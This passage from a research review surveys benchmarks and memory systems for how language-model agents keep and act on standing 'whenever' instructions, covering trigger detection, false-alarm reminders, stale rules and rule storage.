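A model that answers only the question may have failed to detect the trigger, or it may have prioritized the explicit request. The system prompt that told GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance raised the number of reminders from 19 to 65 on 100 overloaded triggers, which is good evidence for the second explanation.

The opposite change was to tell GPT-5.2 to stay silent unless a reminder was absolutely necessary. Its success with plain triggers fell only from 99% to 95%, but with overloaded triggers it fell from 92% to 57%. Although the model had shown that it could make these connections, a general warning against interrupting suppressed many of the reminders when the user had asked for something else.

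A sneeze rule should be less vulnerable to this kind of judgement, because the user has said exactly what to do and how often. The tissue sentence also adds little length to a reply about a formula. But an assistant might still treat the sneeze as irrelevant to the user's main request, especially if the user then describes an urgent problem.

#### The effect on memory systems

A second request in the same message can also keep a memory system from finding the standing instruction, if the system uses the whole message as its search query. In "Achooo! Anyway, can you fix this formula?", most of the text is about the formula, so the best-matching passages are about the formula too.

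In TriggerBench, a plain similarity search retrieved the relevant constraint in 72% of state-tracking cases when the trigger came alone and in 24% when it came with another request. For temporal grounding, the figures were 57% and 15%. In logical adherence, where shared words helped the search, retrieval of the main constraint still fell from 96% to 70%. If the search misses a rule that has left the context window, the model cannot weigh that rule against the other request.

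### Competing tasks within one reply

Mittal's main experiment tested how competing tasks affect compliance within one reply, rather than memory across a conversation. Each of its more than 8,000 prompts was a single message containing both the instruction and the competing work. The prompts began with a writing task and a formatting instruction, such as writing an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added trivia, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic or a news article to summarise, and used programs to check the format.

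These are some of the compliance rates, in per cent:

| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| One trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| A news summary | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Mittal describes the drops as 2% to 21%, though in the detailed results they range from about 1 to 20 points. Adding more work did not always lower compliance further. DeepSeek and Llama complied more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, although the rates for three and five problems have wide margins of error.

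The type of instruction mattered more. When one arithmetic problem was added, compliance with required closing phrases fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other two models. Llama's compliance with instructions to answer in JSON, a structured data format, also fell by 50 points. Compliance with prohibitions fell least. On the ban on commas, it fell by 11 points for DeepSeek and did not fall for the other two models, and no model got worse at avoiding forbidden words. Each type of instruction had only six prompts, so the general contrast is more reliable than any single figure.

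Mittal attributes the contrast to the delay before a closing phrase falls due, but the examples suggest another cause, which is how the replies were scored. In one example, the user asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, then added a news article to summarise. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and then summarised the article. The checker counted this as a failure because "Peace!" did not end the whole reply. Many readers would say that the model had done what the user wanted, since the instruction was about the song and the reply also had to include the summary.

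This kind of ambiguity could affect many of the results. Mittal examined 187 replies in which the model completed the added task correctly but broke an instruction it had followed without that task. In 169 of them, the failure was of a type in which the model typically followed the format in one part of the reply and dropped it in another. Some of these are plain lapses, such as using commas in the arithmetic after the user had banned them from the response. Others are failures only if an instruction attached to one task also applies to the next. The tissue rule largely avoids this ambiguity because the required sentence can appear anywhere in the reply.

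The instructions also interfered with the tasks. All three models lost about 6 to 10 points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions when they had a formatting instruction to follow. Mittal also reports that o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy fell from 93% on one problem without a formatting instruction to 27% on three problems with the instruction, so the instruction may account for only part of the fall. In TriggerBench's maths experiment, by contrast, a pending reminder made little difference to accuracy. Qwen3-235B solved 88.8% of the AIME problems with a constraint earlier in the conversation and 90.7% without one, a gap within the normal variation between runs. The model didn't have to act on the reminder until it had finished the problem, whereas it had to follow a formatting instruction while writing the answer.

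## Does the agent respond when it should not, or after the rule is withdrawn?

One agent offered no tissue for "Achoo!" because its rule said "Achooo!". This was right if the user meant that exact string and wrong if the spelling was only an example. For a sneeze, the second is far more likely. The exact string would matter for a code word. A user who said "whenever I type DONE, save the draft" would not want the agent to save it at "I'm nearly done".

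The test by Castillo-Bolado and colleagues rarely checks whether an agent responds when it should not, and an agent that offered a tissue in every reply would get full marks. Detecting such an agent requires test cases in which it should not offer one.

### Reminders after the problem has gone

Zhang and colleagues included 289 cases in TriggerBench where the reminder is no longer needed. In 156 of them, someone deals with the problem before the trigger arrives. For example, a user who was sharing a screen with a client mentions having stopped, then opens the banking page. In the other 133, the trigger itself is changed so that it no longer breaks the user's rule. For example, an order for an $85 sushi platter becomes one for a $25 chicken sandwich, which is within the user's $50 limit on takeaway orders.

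GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort correctly withheld the reminder in only 43.9% of the negative cases, where the user had already solved the problem, but gave it in 98.2% of the positive ones. GPT-4o withheld it in 82.7% of the negative cases but gave it in only 62.9% of the positive ones. A test that scored only the positive cases would have ranked GPT-5.2 far ahead without detecting its unnecessary reminders.

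The judge counted a false alarm only when it found the original reminder in a reply, so other unnecessary remarks did not lower the score. Negative cases were also slightly harder for people to judge. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of replies and disagreed on about 8% of the negative ones, compared with 2.5% of the positive ones without an added request.

GPT-4.1 had passed a version of each case without the unrelated conversation, so the cases were solvable. At the ordinary length, it gave an unnecessary reminder in 23% of them. Some of that difference may be chance, since the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4.1 had passed. But the extra conversation probably also made it harder for the model to connect the original problem with the later message that resolved it.

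### Discrimination and readiness to speak

An agent can give more unnecessary reminders because it is worse at recognising when one is needed, or because it responds to weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates these two causes. It assumes that each occasion provides some amount of evidence that a reminder is due, and that the agent gives one when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both correct reminders (hits) and unnecessary ones (false alarms).

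The calculation starts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of positive cases that get the required response, which is the same as the compliance rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that get it. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in the two kinds of case, the distance between the curves is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. An agent that responds equally often whether or not a response is due, such as one that offers a tissue in every reply, has a d′ of zero.

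GPT-5.2's hit rate of 98.2% gives a z of 2.09, and its false-alarm rate of 56.1% gives a z of 0.15, so its d′ is about 1.9. For GPT-4o, the rates are 62.9% and 17.3%, the z values are 0.33 and −0.94, and d′ is about 1.3. GPT-5.2 is better at distinguishing cases where it should respond from cases where it should not, but it is also much more likely to respond in both. The table repeats the calculation for other models at ordinary length.

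| Model | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 57.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 23.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 92.8 | 37.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 56.1 | 1.9 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4o at distinguishing when to respond from when to stay silent. Its hit rate was much higher because it responded more often. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's d′, which measures this ability, from 1.1 to 1.9 and barely changed its false-alarm rate.

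These figures are approximate because the hits and false alarms come from different mixtures of cases. The positive cases cover all five scenario types, but the negative cases omit temporal grounding and attention recovery. A negative temporal case would often require the user to mention a safe time, which would reveal the arithmetic. A negative attention-recovery case would require the user to announce a return to the interrupted task, which would make the test pointless.

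The mismatch probably does not change GPT-5.2's result much. GPT-5.2 missed only nine positive cases in total, so its d′ would still be about 1.7 even if all nine came from the three types with negative versions. GPT-4o's d′ is less certain because that model missed many more.

A model can also appear more selective in a long conversation only because it gives fewer reminders overall. At 40,000 tokens, Qwen3-235B without reasoning withheld unnecessary reminders in 82.7% of negative cases, up from 69.9% at ordinary length. But its hit rate fell from 68.7% to 37.5%, and its d′ fell from 1.0 to 0.6.

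GPT-4.1 gave more unwanted reminders when a memory system chose what it read. It correctly withheld the reminder in 76.8% of the cases where none was due when it read the whole conversation, but in only 54.7% to 62.6% with each of four memory systems. One likely reason is that a memory system can retrieve the user's message about sharing a screen but miss the later message about having stopped.

### Changing the prompt or asking for the reminder

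The system prompt probably encouraged some of the false alarms. In the non-coding scenarios, it told models that a reminder was "better than letting the user forget", which may partly explain why GPT-5.2 spoke up so often.

The prompt that made GPT-4o more vigilant raised its false alarms from 7 to 28 in a sample of 60 negative cases, and the prompt that made GPT-5.2 more reserved lowered its false alarms from 35 to 27. Neither model became better at distinguishing triggers from non-triggers. Combined with the hit rates on plain triggers, these changes lowered d′ from 1.4 to 1.3 for GPT-4o and from 2.1 to 1.8 for GPT-5.2. The sample is too small to show that the prompts made discrimination worse, but the results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that prompting mainly trades one kind of error for the other.

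A request from the user worked better. The explicit requests for a heads-up that raised GPT-4.1's hit rate increased false alarms at most moderately. Each cell below gives the figure without the request, then with it.

| Type and length | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, ordinary | 57.4, 100.0 | 17.6, 26.8 | 1.1, 3.2 |
| State tracking, 40,000 tokens | 31.5, 80.6 | 16.7, 26.8 | 0.5, 1.5 |
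| Logical adherence, ordinary | 96.2, 99.2 | 21.8, 21.8 | 2.6, 3.2 |
| Logical adherence, 40,000 tokens | 90.2, 98.5 | 30.8, 24.1 | 1.8, 2.9 |

The calculation counts 108 hits out of 108 as 107.5 because a perfect hit rate has no finite z-score. These d′ values are more trustworthy than the others because their positive and negative cases come from the same type of scenario.

The request raised d′ in all four rows. Lowering the model's threshold would not by itself change d′, so the request also helped GPT-4.1 work out when a reminder was due. That is encouraging for standing rules, which always include such a request. The model still gave a reminder in about a quarter of the cases that didn't need one. Those cases all closely resemble a real trigger, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary messages should be far lower.

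### What an unnecessary reminder costs

A reasonable objection is that false alarms matter less than misses. A user who has already stopped sharing a screen can ignore a warning in a second or two, whereas a user who gets no warning when one is needed could show a client their bank account. On this view, GPT-5.2's readiness to respond is sensible.

The strength of the argument depends partly on how often reminders are needed. Suppose an assistant meets 100 occasions that look like triggers, and half of them call for a reminder. At the rates above, GPT-5.2 would miss about 18 fewer than GPT-4o and give about 19 more unnecessary reminders, so it would be the better choice if a miss is even slightly worse than an unnecessary reminder. If only 10 of the 100 call for a reminder, GPT-5.2 would miss about 3.5 fewer and give about 35 more unnecessary reminders, so a miss would have to be about ten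 times as bad as an unnecessary reminder for GPT-5.2 to be the better choice.

People may also stop reading reminders if most of them are unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users may differ about when an assistant should step in, and they did not ask ordinary users. A standing rule settles part of this question because the user has already said when to respond. An extra tissue is harmless, but if the rule tells an agent to send an email or place an order, the user may have to undo the results of a false alarm.

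### A simulated week of tasks

Liu and Gabriel designed PM-Bench to penalise both kinds of error. They adapted Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to test whether people remember errands during imaginary days. The agent goes through seven days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday activities, and decides whether to carry out any tasks from a menu.

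In one example, set at breakfast, the menu of actions includes taking an antibiotic, finishing an intake form, grabbing a grocery bag, picking up a hold and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. The other options are either tasks for later or lures, which are distractors that are never due. The week has 81 scored tasks and 74 lures.

Some tasks depend on information that isn't in the scene, such as the time or a new email, so the agent must check for it before acting. An automated player that makes all the necessary checks can complete every task in the week that hasn't been cancelled.

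The main score, Set-F1, compares the actions an agent chose with those that were due. A true positive (TP) is a due action that the agent chose, a false positive (FP) is a chosen action that was not due, and a false negative (FN) is a due action that the agent left out:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose that three tasks are due, namely sending a budget note, joining a rescheduled call and checking in with a manager. Counting this step alone, several choices would give these scores:

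| What the agent chooses | TP | FP | FN | Set-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three due tasks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The note and the call | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| All three and five other actions | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| The note and one other action | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |

The actual score adds up the three counts over the whole week before applying the formula. An agent may choose at most eight actions per step. If it chose eight every time and included all 81 due tasks, it would have a perfect hit rate but an F1 of only about 22%, because it would also have 559 false positives.

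#### The baseline results

Eight models, each running the week once as a single agent without extra support, averaged an F1 of 60.0%, with individual scores ranging from 42.0% for Qwen3-8B to 78.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Their average precision was 66.7%, so about a third of the actions they chose were not due. The eight runs produced 199 false positives, or about 25 per agent over the week. The average F1 and precision together imply that the agents carried out roughly 55% of the due tasks.

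In PM-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in a setup that let agents switch on periodic prompts to check for updates. The abstract misleadingly lists the best result as 65.1%, by a GPT-5.4 agent, but the detailed results show that this is the average of all eight models in that setup.

The test's instruction "If you are unsure, you may still act" may increase false positives by encouraging agents to guess. The menu also makes remembering easier because it lists the antibiotic at the moment the agent should take it, whereas a user's sneeze comes with no list of possible responses. PM-Bench therefore mainly tests whether agents choose the right moment, and its scores may overestimate how well an agent would do if it also had to remember what to do.

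Most of the tasks are also due only once. The week includes 28 regular tasks, such as taking medicine, but no rule that applies whenever the user does a particular thing.

### Changed and cancelled tasks

In PM-Bench, six tasks get a new time, three get other new instructions, and two are cancelled. In one example, the agent first has to pick up a replacement filter when a hardware counter clears, but a later message tells it to wait for a follow-up text instead. If it still goes when the counter clears and does nothing when the text arrives, it makes one false positive and one false negative.

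The agents in the baseline setup carried out only 37.5% of the changed tasks at the right time. They did somewhat better on tasks announced on one day and due on a later day, completing 44.6%. In one failure, a GPT-5.4 agent had a task from an earlier day and some new tasks due in the same step, and did only the new ones.

Neither figure directly measures whether an agent stops when told to. The 37.5% matches 27 successes out of 72, or nine changed tasks for each of eight models, so it appears to leave out the two cancelled tasks. The only correct response to a cancelled task is to avoid it. Cancelled tasks can stay on the menu so the software can detect an agent acting on an old plan, but Liu and Gabriel don't report how often agents did this. Even if they did, the baseline would provide only 16 examples, from two cancellations for each of eight models.

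Failures on changed tasks are also ambiguous, because the agent may have followed the old instruction or done nothing under either version. In one Qwen3-32B run, a task moved to 11:00 became due at the same time as a routine dose of medicine. The agent checked the clock and took the medicine but forgot the moved task, which is an ordinary miss.

Other tests, including GoodAI's, leave the same gap. In *SEQUOR*, the 50-turn test of always-on instructions, the judge checked only the instructions in force, so a model that kept obeying a replaced instruction alongside the new one could have scored the same as a model that dropped the old one. In TriggerBench, users resolve the problem behind a reminder but don't withdraw the rule to give reminders.

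None of these experiments tests the simplest case, in which a user says "You can stop offering tissues now" and later sneezes. Their results give some reason to expect mistakes, since models often acted on a concern after the user had resolved it. But an explicit withdrawal is clearer than a passing remark that the user has stopped sharing their screen, so agents may respond to it much better.

### Rules that spill into other work

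A user may also start a new task without mentioning the old rule. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 350 conversations in which a rule or assumption belonged to an earlier task. In one example, the user works on a safety-critical system whose outputs must follow a strict XML template, a fixed arrangement of labelled data. The user then asks for a battery voltage as a plain number, for a quick local check that is "not production". The right answer is 11.84, but the model returns the full template.

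An agent can always answer the final request correctly without the earlier conversation, so the researchers compared replies with and without it. They combined correctness, format, relevance and efficiency into one score. On these 350 cases, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 87.1% without the history and 47.0% with the full history. Qwen3-30B's average fell much less, from 85.8% to 77.0%.

A comparison on a subset of the cases suggests that the old rule was responsible for the low scores. The average score was 92.3% with no history and 94.4% with a similar history that lacked the misleading rule, but it fell to 31.1% when the rule was included. With only a quarter of the misleading history, the average was still just 36.0%, so the problem did not require a long conversation.

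The size of the effect depends partly on which model judges the answers. When the misleading history was present, GPT-5.2 rated correctness at 45% on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it at about 70%. Both gave ratings of around 97% or more without that history. Much of the loss in the combined score came from format and efficiency, as expected when a model puts the right number inside an unwanted template.

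Another set of cases shows that an agent can apply a restriction to the wrong person even when the user has clearly said whom it covers. In one example, a user explains that a child has a rare disorder that makes epinephrine, the standard emergency drug for a severe allergic reaction, unsafe for him. The user then asks about another child without the disorder. The model refused to recommend the drug for the second child when the user had angrily insulted it for recommending the drug for the first, but it answered correctly in a polite version with the same medical facts. Across these cases, the average correctness score was 66.4% with the abusive feedback and 91.1% without it.

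Wang and colleagues deliberately left out phrases such as "ignore previous rules", so the model had to infer that the old rule no longer applied. That makes *MemTrapBench* a useful counterpart to *SEQUOR*, which required the model to keep following an instruction through many changes of subject. A model that readily drops old rules would do well on *MemTrapBench* and badly on *SEQUOR*, and one that rarely drops them would do the opposite. To do well on both, a model has to work out how far each rule was meant to extend. This is fairly easy for the sneeze rule, since people sneeze during all kinds of work, but "Explain the error before you fix it" could reasonably apply to one project or to every project.

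#### Memories carried into new conversations

The same problem can arise between conversations. Many chat assistants store facts about a user and add them to the system prompt of later chats, where the model sees them whether or not they are relevant. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle irrelevant facts. In 200 cases, the stored facts included some from a different area of the user's life, such as education or work, that weren't needed to answer the question. A judging model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of these facts, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a failure.

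The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. In another 200 cases, where a stored belief or personal attribute could bias the answer to a neutral question, the median was 97%. The researchers found these cases with a search program that favoured combinations of memories and questions that made three models fail, then tested the best candidates on three more. The rates therefore don't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. The researchers also studied stored facts rather than standing rules.

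An assistant that ignores everything it has stored can do well on a leakage test alone, just as one that responds constantly can do well on hit rate alone. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore added 100 cases in which the model needed a stored fact to answer well. Performance on these cases was only weakly related to performance on the others. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both kinds of inappropriate use, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using facts when they were needed.

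GPT-5.2 did well on this test but gave many unnecessary reminders in TriggerBench. The two tests require different kinds of restraint, and TriggerBench's system prompt told the model to look out for things the user might forget. A model's false-alarm rate in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in another.

Wang and colleagues also tried warning the model in the prompt that the user may have moved on to a new task, and telling it to focus on the latest request. When the models had the full history, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 11.8 points and Qwen3-30B's by 4.2 on a sample of 200 cases from the whole benchmark. It did not lower either model's score on LongMemEval, an older test of questions about past conversations. Neither test shows whether the warning would also make a model drop a standing rule that still applies.

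## What keeps the rule available and active?

An agent that misses a trigger, such as a sneeze, may have lost the rule, failed to connect it with the trigger, or treated it as already completed. Each failure needs a different remedy. Software can recover a lost rule by searching old messages, which works very well when the trigger repeats a distinctive word from the rule. When the wording doesn't match, the agent is more likely to have the rule available if the software always keeps a copy in its context. Getting the agent to act on a rule that is already in its context is harder. The most promising method stores each rule as a record with a condition, an action and a status, and checks the records at every step, though it has been tested mostly on tasks that are due only once.

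### Searching for a rule that has left the window

Recent models, like those of 2024, lose information when old messages are dropped from their context. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents built on four GPT-5-class models a six-turn trip task with five facts to remember and a limited context window. Without a memory system, the agents recalled none of the facts. With a searchable memory store, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, depending on the model.

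The store still held every fact these agents failed to recall. They had each saved up to 17 items but searched only once per run, and the search returned just eight items, some duplicates. When the software blocked duplicate entries, 18 of 20 runs were perfect.

In that task, a question prompted the agent to search its memory. A sneeze is not a question, so an agent that decides when to search may never do so. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues tested both this kind of agent and agents that search automatically. MemoryBank searches whenever a message arrives. MemGPT keeps a small "core" memory in view and lets the model decide when to search the rest. GoodAI's own agent writes several search queries for each message and also keeps a scratchpad in view. The table shows how many of the three triggers each agent answered in the first, second and third test.

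| Memory system and model | 32,000 span | 120,000 span | 200,000 span | 500,000 span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodAI, Llama 3 70B | all | all | all | all |
| GoodAI, GPT-4o-mini | all | all | all | all |
| GoodAI, GPT-4 turbo | all | all | all | 2, 3, 3 |
| GoodAI, Claude 3 Opus | 2, 0, 3 | 3, 1, 3 | all | 0, 0, 3 |
| MemoryBank, GPT-4o-mini | all | all | all | all |
| MemGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 0, 0, 3 | all | all | 0, 0, 3 |

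Llama 3 70B answered no triggers at these spans on its own. With GoodAI's memory system, it answered all of them using a context window of only 8,000 tokens. MemoryBank also answered every trigger, although its total score at 500,000 tokens was 3.6 out of 11. A memory system can evidently do well on trigger rules even if it does badly on most other tasks.

The wording of the rule explains much of this. These systems turn each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar words or meanings get similar lists. When a message arrives, the software retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the message's. "Achooo!" appears in the rule and almost nowhere else in a conversation about shopping and trivia, so the rule should rank near the top when the user sneezes. An earlier sneeze matches even better, and retrieving it may also bring back the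 agent's reply, which helps if it was the tissue sentence but could mislead the model if it was "Bless you!"

MemGPT's twelve misses all came in four tests in which it answered nothing. The model may have been copying a stored mistake, or it may have saved the rule to its core memory in some tests and not in others. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

Automatic search was not enough for Claude 3 Opus, which answered 24 of the 36 triggers in the table with GoodAI's memory system and 22 without it. The same system raised Llama to a perfect score, so performance also depends on how well a model writes search queries and uses what they return.

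When a trigger doesn't resemble the rule, a memory system can store extra descriptions to search. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records everyday events together with future situations in which they might matter. For example, a note that the user has run out of oat milk could include a cue about passing a grocery store. This resembles T-Mem's notes, but ProMemAgent also links each event to later developments, so a search that finds the note about running out can also find that someone has since bought milk. In a test with 200 events per timeline, ProMemAgent beat the strongest competing method by 9.7 points of F1, a score that penalizes both missed and unnecessary help.

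### What a summary can lose

Replacing a long conversation with a summary can make a model's answers much worse. In the clearest published example, Hong and colleagues compared ways of shortening conversations of more than 60 turns for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A judging model rated the answers out of 10. The average was 6.32 with the full history, 5.03 with only the last five exchanges, and 1.49 with a rolling summary, which the software updates as the conversation grows. In conversations of 5 to 12 turns, the summary lowered the score much less, from 7.77 with the full history to 6.83.

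These scores measure overall answer quality, so they don't show how often a summary dropped a standing instruction. The 1.49 is also suspiciously low. A reasonable summary should be at least as useful as keeping only the last five exchanges, so the small model may have written or used its summaries badly. A stronger model might lose much less.

Even a good summariser can lose a rule over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of preserving the rule, and no rewrite can recover what an earlier one lost, the rule has a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. A sneeze rule looks especially expendable during a long stretch without sneezes, because nothing recent suggests that anyone will need it. The safest course is to copy standing instructions word for word and keep them outside the summary.

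### Keeping the rule permanently in view

Zhang and colleagues compared searching for information with keeping it in the prompt. They tested GPT-4.1 with the whole conversation, with a plain search for the six most similar earlier turns, and with a simplified version of Letta, the successor to MemGPT. This version has a core memory of up to 2,000 characters that always appears in the system prompt. After each turn, a language model decides whether to add to the core memory, replace part of it or leave it alone. Other material goes into a searchable archive. These are the percentages of correct responses at ordinary length.

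| What GPT-4.1 read | Gave the reminder, trigger alone | Gave the reminder, with another request | Withheld an unneeded reminder | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 |
| Search results | 68.9 | 27.9 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| Core memory and archive search | 75.2 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 62.3 |

Search did worse than reading the full conversation, even when the conversation was longer. At 40,000 tokens, search scored 38.3% overall, compared with 45.2% for reading the full conversation. Most TriggerBench triggers share no distinctive word with the earlier information, so search had no word like "Achooo!" to match.

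One example shows the benefit of core memory. During a conversation about photography, a user mentions an anniversary toast at 4:45 pm, and later asks for the time while organising camera files. The search systems returned passages about photography, but core memory already contained the toast, so the model did not need to search for it.

Core memory held the relevant information in 93% of the scenarios about times and deadlines, while the archive search found it in only 4%. Because core memory doesn't depend on the wording of the latest message, it also keeps a rule available when that message asks for something else. But it only helps if the model saves the right things. In scenarios about interrupted tasks, core memory held the relevant information less than 2% of the time, and the agent depended on the archive.

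Core memory's small overall advantage is also less encouraging than it looks. With core memory, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give reminders, including unnecessary ones, which helps its overall score because the benchmark has more than three times as many cases that need a reminder as cases that don't. With plain triggers, d′, which measures how well an agent tells the two kinds of case apart, was about 1.4 when the agent had the whole conversation and 0.8 when it had either search or core memory.

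A "whenever" rule is a better candidate for core memory than a passing remark, because the user has said outright that it will matter later. The sneeze rule is about 70 characters long, so a 2,000-character memory could hold more than two dozen rules of that length if it held nothing else.

#### A separate place for instructions

*Rhea* describes a system designed to keep standing instructions in the model's input, because a similarity search is likely to leave them out when they have little in common with the current question. For example, a search based on a question about sport would probably miss "start all responses with 'O'". The system places standing instructions, in their original wording, at the front of the input on every turn and searches only the rest of the conversation.

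In the later account by Hong and colleagues, the model's adherence score was 5.76 with the ordinary full history. The score fell to 1.95 when the system searched the history but had no separate place for instructions, because the search helped remove the text the model needed to obey. Adding that separate place raised the score to 8.18.

The system first has to recognise a standing instruction. It looks for phrases such as "all future responses must" and uses a small language model to classify messages that the phrases don't settle. On a test set of 418 messages, the recogniser found 89% of the standing instructions, but about 38% of the messages it picked out were ordinary ones. Including ordinary messages is probably less harmful than missing instructions. Leaving out every genuine instruction lowered the adherence score to about 2.0, while adding one ordinary message lowered it only to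 about 7.7. The second test doesn't show what happens when dozens of unwanted entries build up.

The classifier could still miss a sneeze rule, because its prompt defines a global instruction as one that affects all later responses, and the sneeze rule affects only replies to sneezes. The published method also adds instructions without describing any way to remove them. If the user later said "You can stop offering tissues", at best both messages would stay at the front and the model would follow the later one.

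### Reminders

Repeating a rule can make it easier to find and signal that it still matters. Mittal found that a reminder format restored compliance to 90–100% when models had other work to do. However, the prompts with the reminder also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do and the improvement can't all be credited to the reminder. A fair test would keep every task the same and add only the repeated instruction.

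For a model with a 128,000-token window, one reminder every 120,000 tokens would be enough to keep a copy of the rule in the window, or four reminders in a 500,000-token conversation. Keeping compliance high probably takes more reminders, because compliance in the *SEQUOR* experiments fell steeply at lengths well within the window.

Agents can also repeat the facts themselves. When Khan and Lipizzi told agents to restate the facts in every reply, the agents recalled all five, slightly better than with the searchable store. But the cost grows with the conversation, because the model must process earlier restatements again on later turns. By turn 25, the version of the store that blocked duplicates was cheaper for every model and equally accurate.

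Repeating a single 24-token rule in every reply adds only about 24,000 tokens over a thousand replies. The bigger problem is that the user would have to read about tissues in every answer. Software can avoid this by inserting the reminder where the user doesn't see it, so that it works much like a core memory.

### Storing rules as records

A visible rule is still only text, and the model has to work out each time whether it applies. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, give part of that work to ordinary code. Their Prospective Intention Store holds each commitment as a record with a condition, an action and a status, which can be pending, done or cancelled. Take a request from PM-Bench to book an appointment when a slot opens in an online portal. At each step of the simulated week, the system does the following:

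1. **Form.** The model looks for new commitments and writes a record for each: "a slot opens in the portal", "book the appointment", "pending".
2. **Revise.** It checks whether new information changes an existing record. It can change the condition, replace the action or cancel the record.
3. **Filter.** Code removes records that can't be due yet, such as those for another day. It keeps the appointment because nobody has checked the portal.
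4. **Query.** The model can ask to see the portal, and the software adds the answer to the available evidence.
5. **Decide.** The model chooses the actions that are due, and code marks their records as done.

The model never has to manage the whole list itself, and a cancelled task can't come up again just because its old wording resembles the latest message. Each result below comes from one simulated week and gives the score without the store first, then the score with it.

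| Model | F1 (%) | Changed tasks missed, out of 9 | Tasks from an earlier day missed, out of 7 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7, 82.9 | 5, 2 | 4, 0 | 5, 7 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2, 66.2 | 9, 7 | 6, 2 | 11, 12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4, 70.1 | 8, 3 | 6, 2 | 15, 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8, 57.2 | 5, 5 | 7, 4 | 48, 38 |

All four models improved, and most of the gain came from fewer misses. The very small Gemma model went from near-total failure to a respectable score. Zhao and Wu compare their results with the eight-model average of 65.1%, but DeepSeek's 82.9% is only about four points above GPT-5.4's score, the best from the earlier runs.

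Some of the improvement may come from checking more sources rather than better memory. With the store, DeepSeek took 16.4 minutes to complete the week, up from 1.3, partly because it made more queries. A sneeze appears in the chat without any query, so the extra queries would not help an agent follow the sneeze rule.

The last step, marking a record as done, is also a problem for standing rules. It suits an appointment, which happens once, but a "whenever I sneeze" rule has to stay active. Unless the code made an exception, the system would offer a tissue after the first sneeze and then retire the rule.

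#### Rules that stay active after use

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRO-MEMORY, a system that labels each intention "once" or "recurring". The system removes a one-off intention from the active list after the agent acts on it, but keeps a recurring one for the next occasion. It removes either kind if the user withdraws it.

When the user changes a task, Zhao and Wu's store rewrites the record, while PRO-MEMORY keeps the original objective, links it to the messages that support it, and adds later changes as further evidence. PRO-MEMORY's approach takes more interpretation, but a mistaken update doesn't erase the user's original request.

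When new information arrives, the model selects some pending intentions and compares their history with the present situation. It can act, look for a missing fact, wait, or conclude that someone has already met or withdrawn the objective. A separate step then combines the remembered action with what the agent was already planning to do. An intention stays pending if the agent considered acting on it but did not.

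That last step could cause trouble when a message contains both a sneeze and a request for help. The system gives priority to the agent's own plans and adds remembered actions only if there is room. A chat reply has room for both a tissue and a corrected formula. In an interface that allows only one action at a time, the agent would correct the formula instead of offering a tissue.

On PM-Bench, PRO-MEMORY raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52.2% without a memory system to 76.0% and cut its false alarms from 18 to 8 over the 80 steps. The next best memory system scored 72.7%. With PRO-MEMORY, a Claude Haiku model improved from 45.6% to 73.2%, and its false alarms fell from 46 to 6. PRO-MEMORY therefore balances acting when required against avoiding false alarms better than a system that only makes the agent readier to act.

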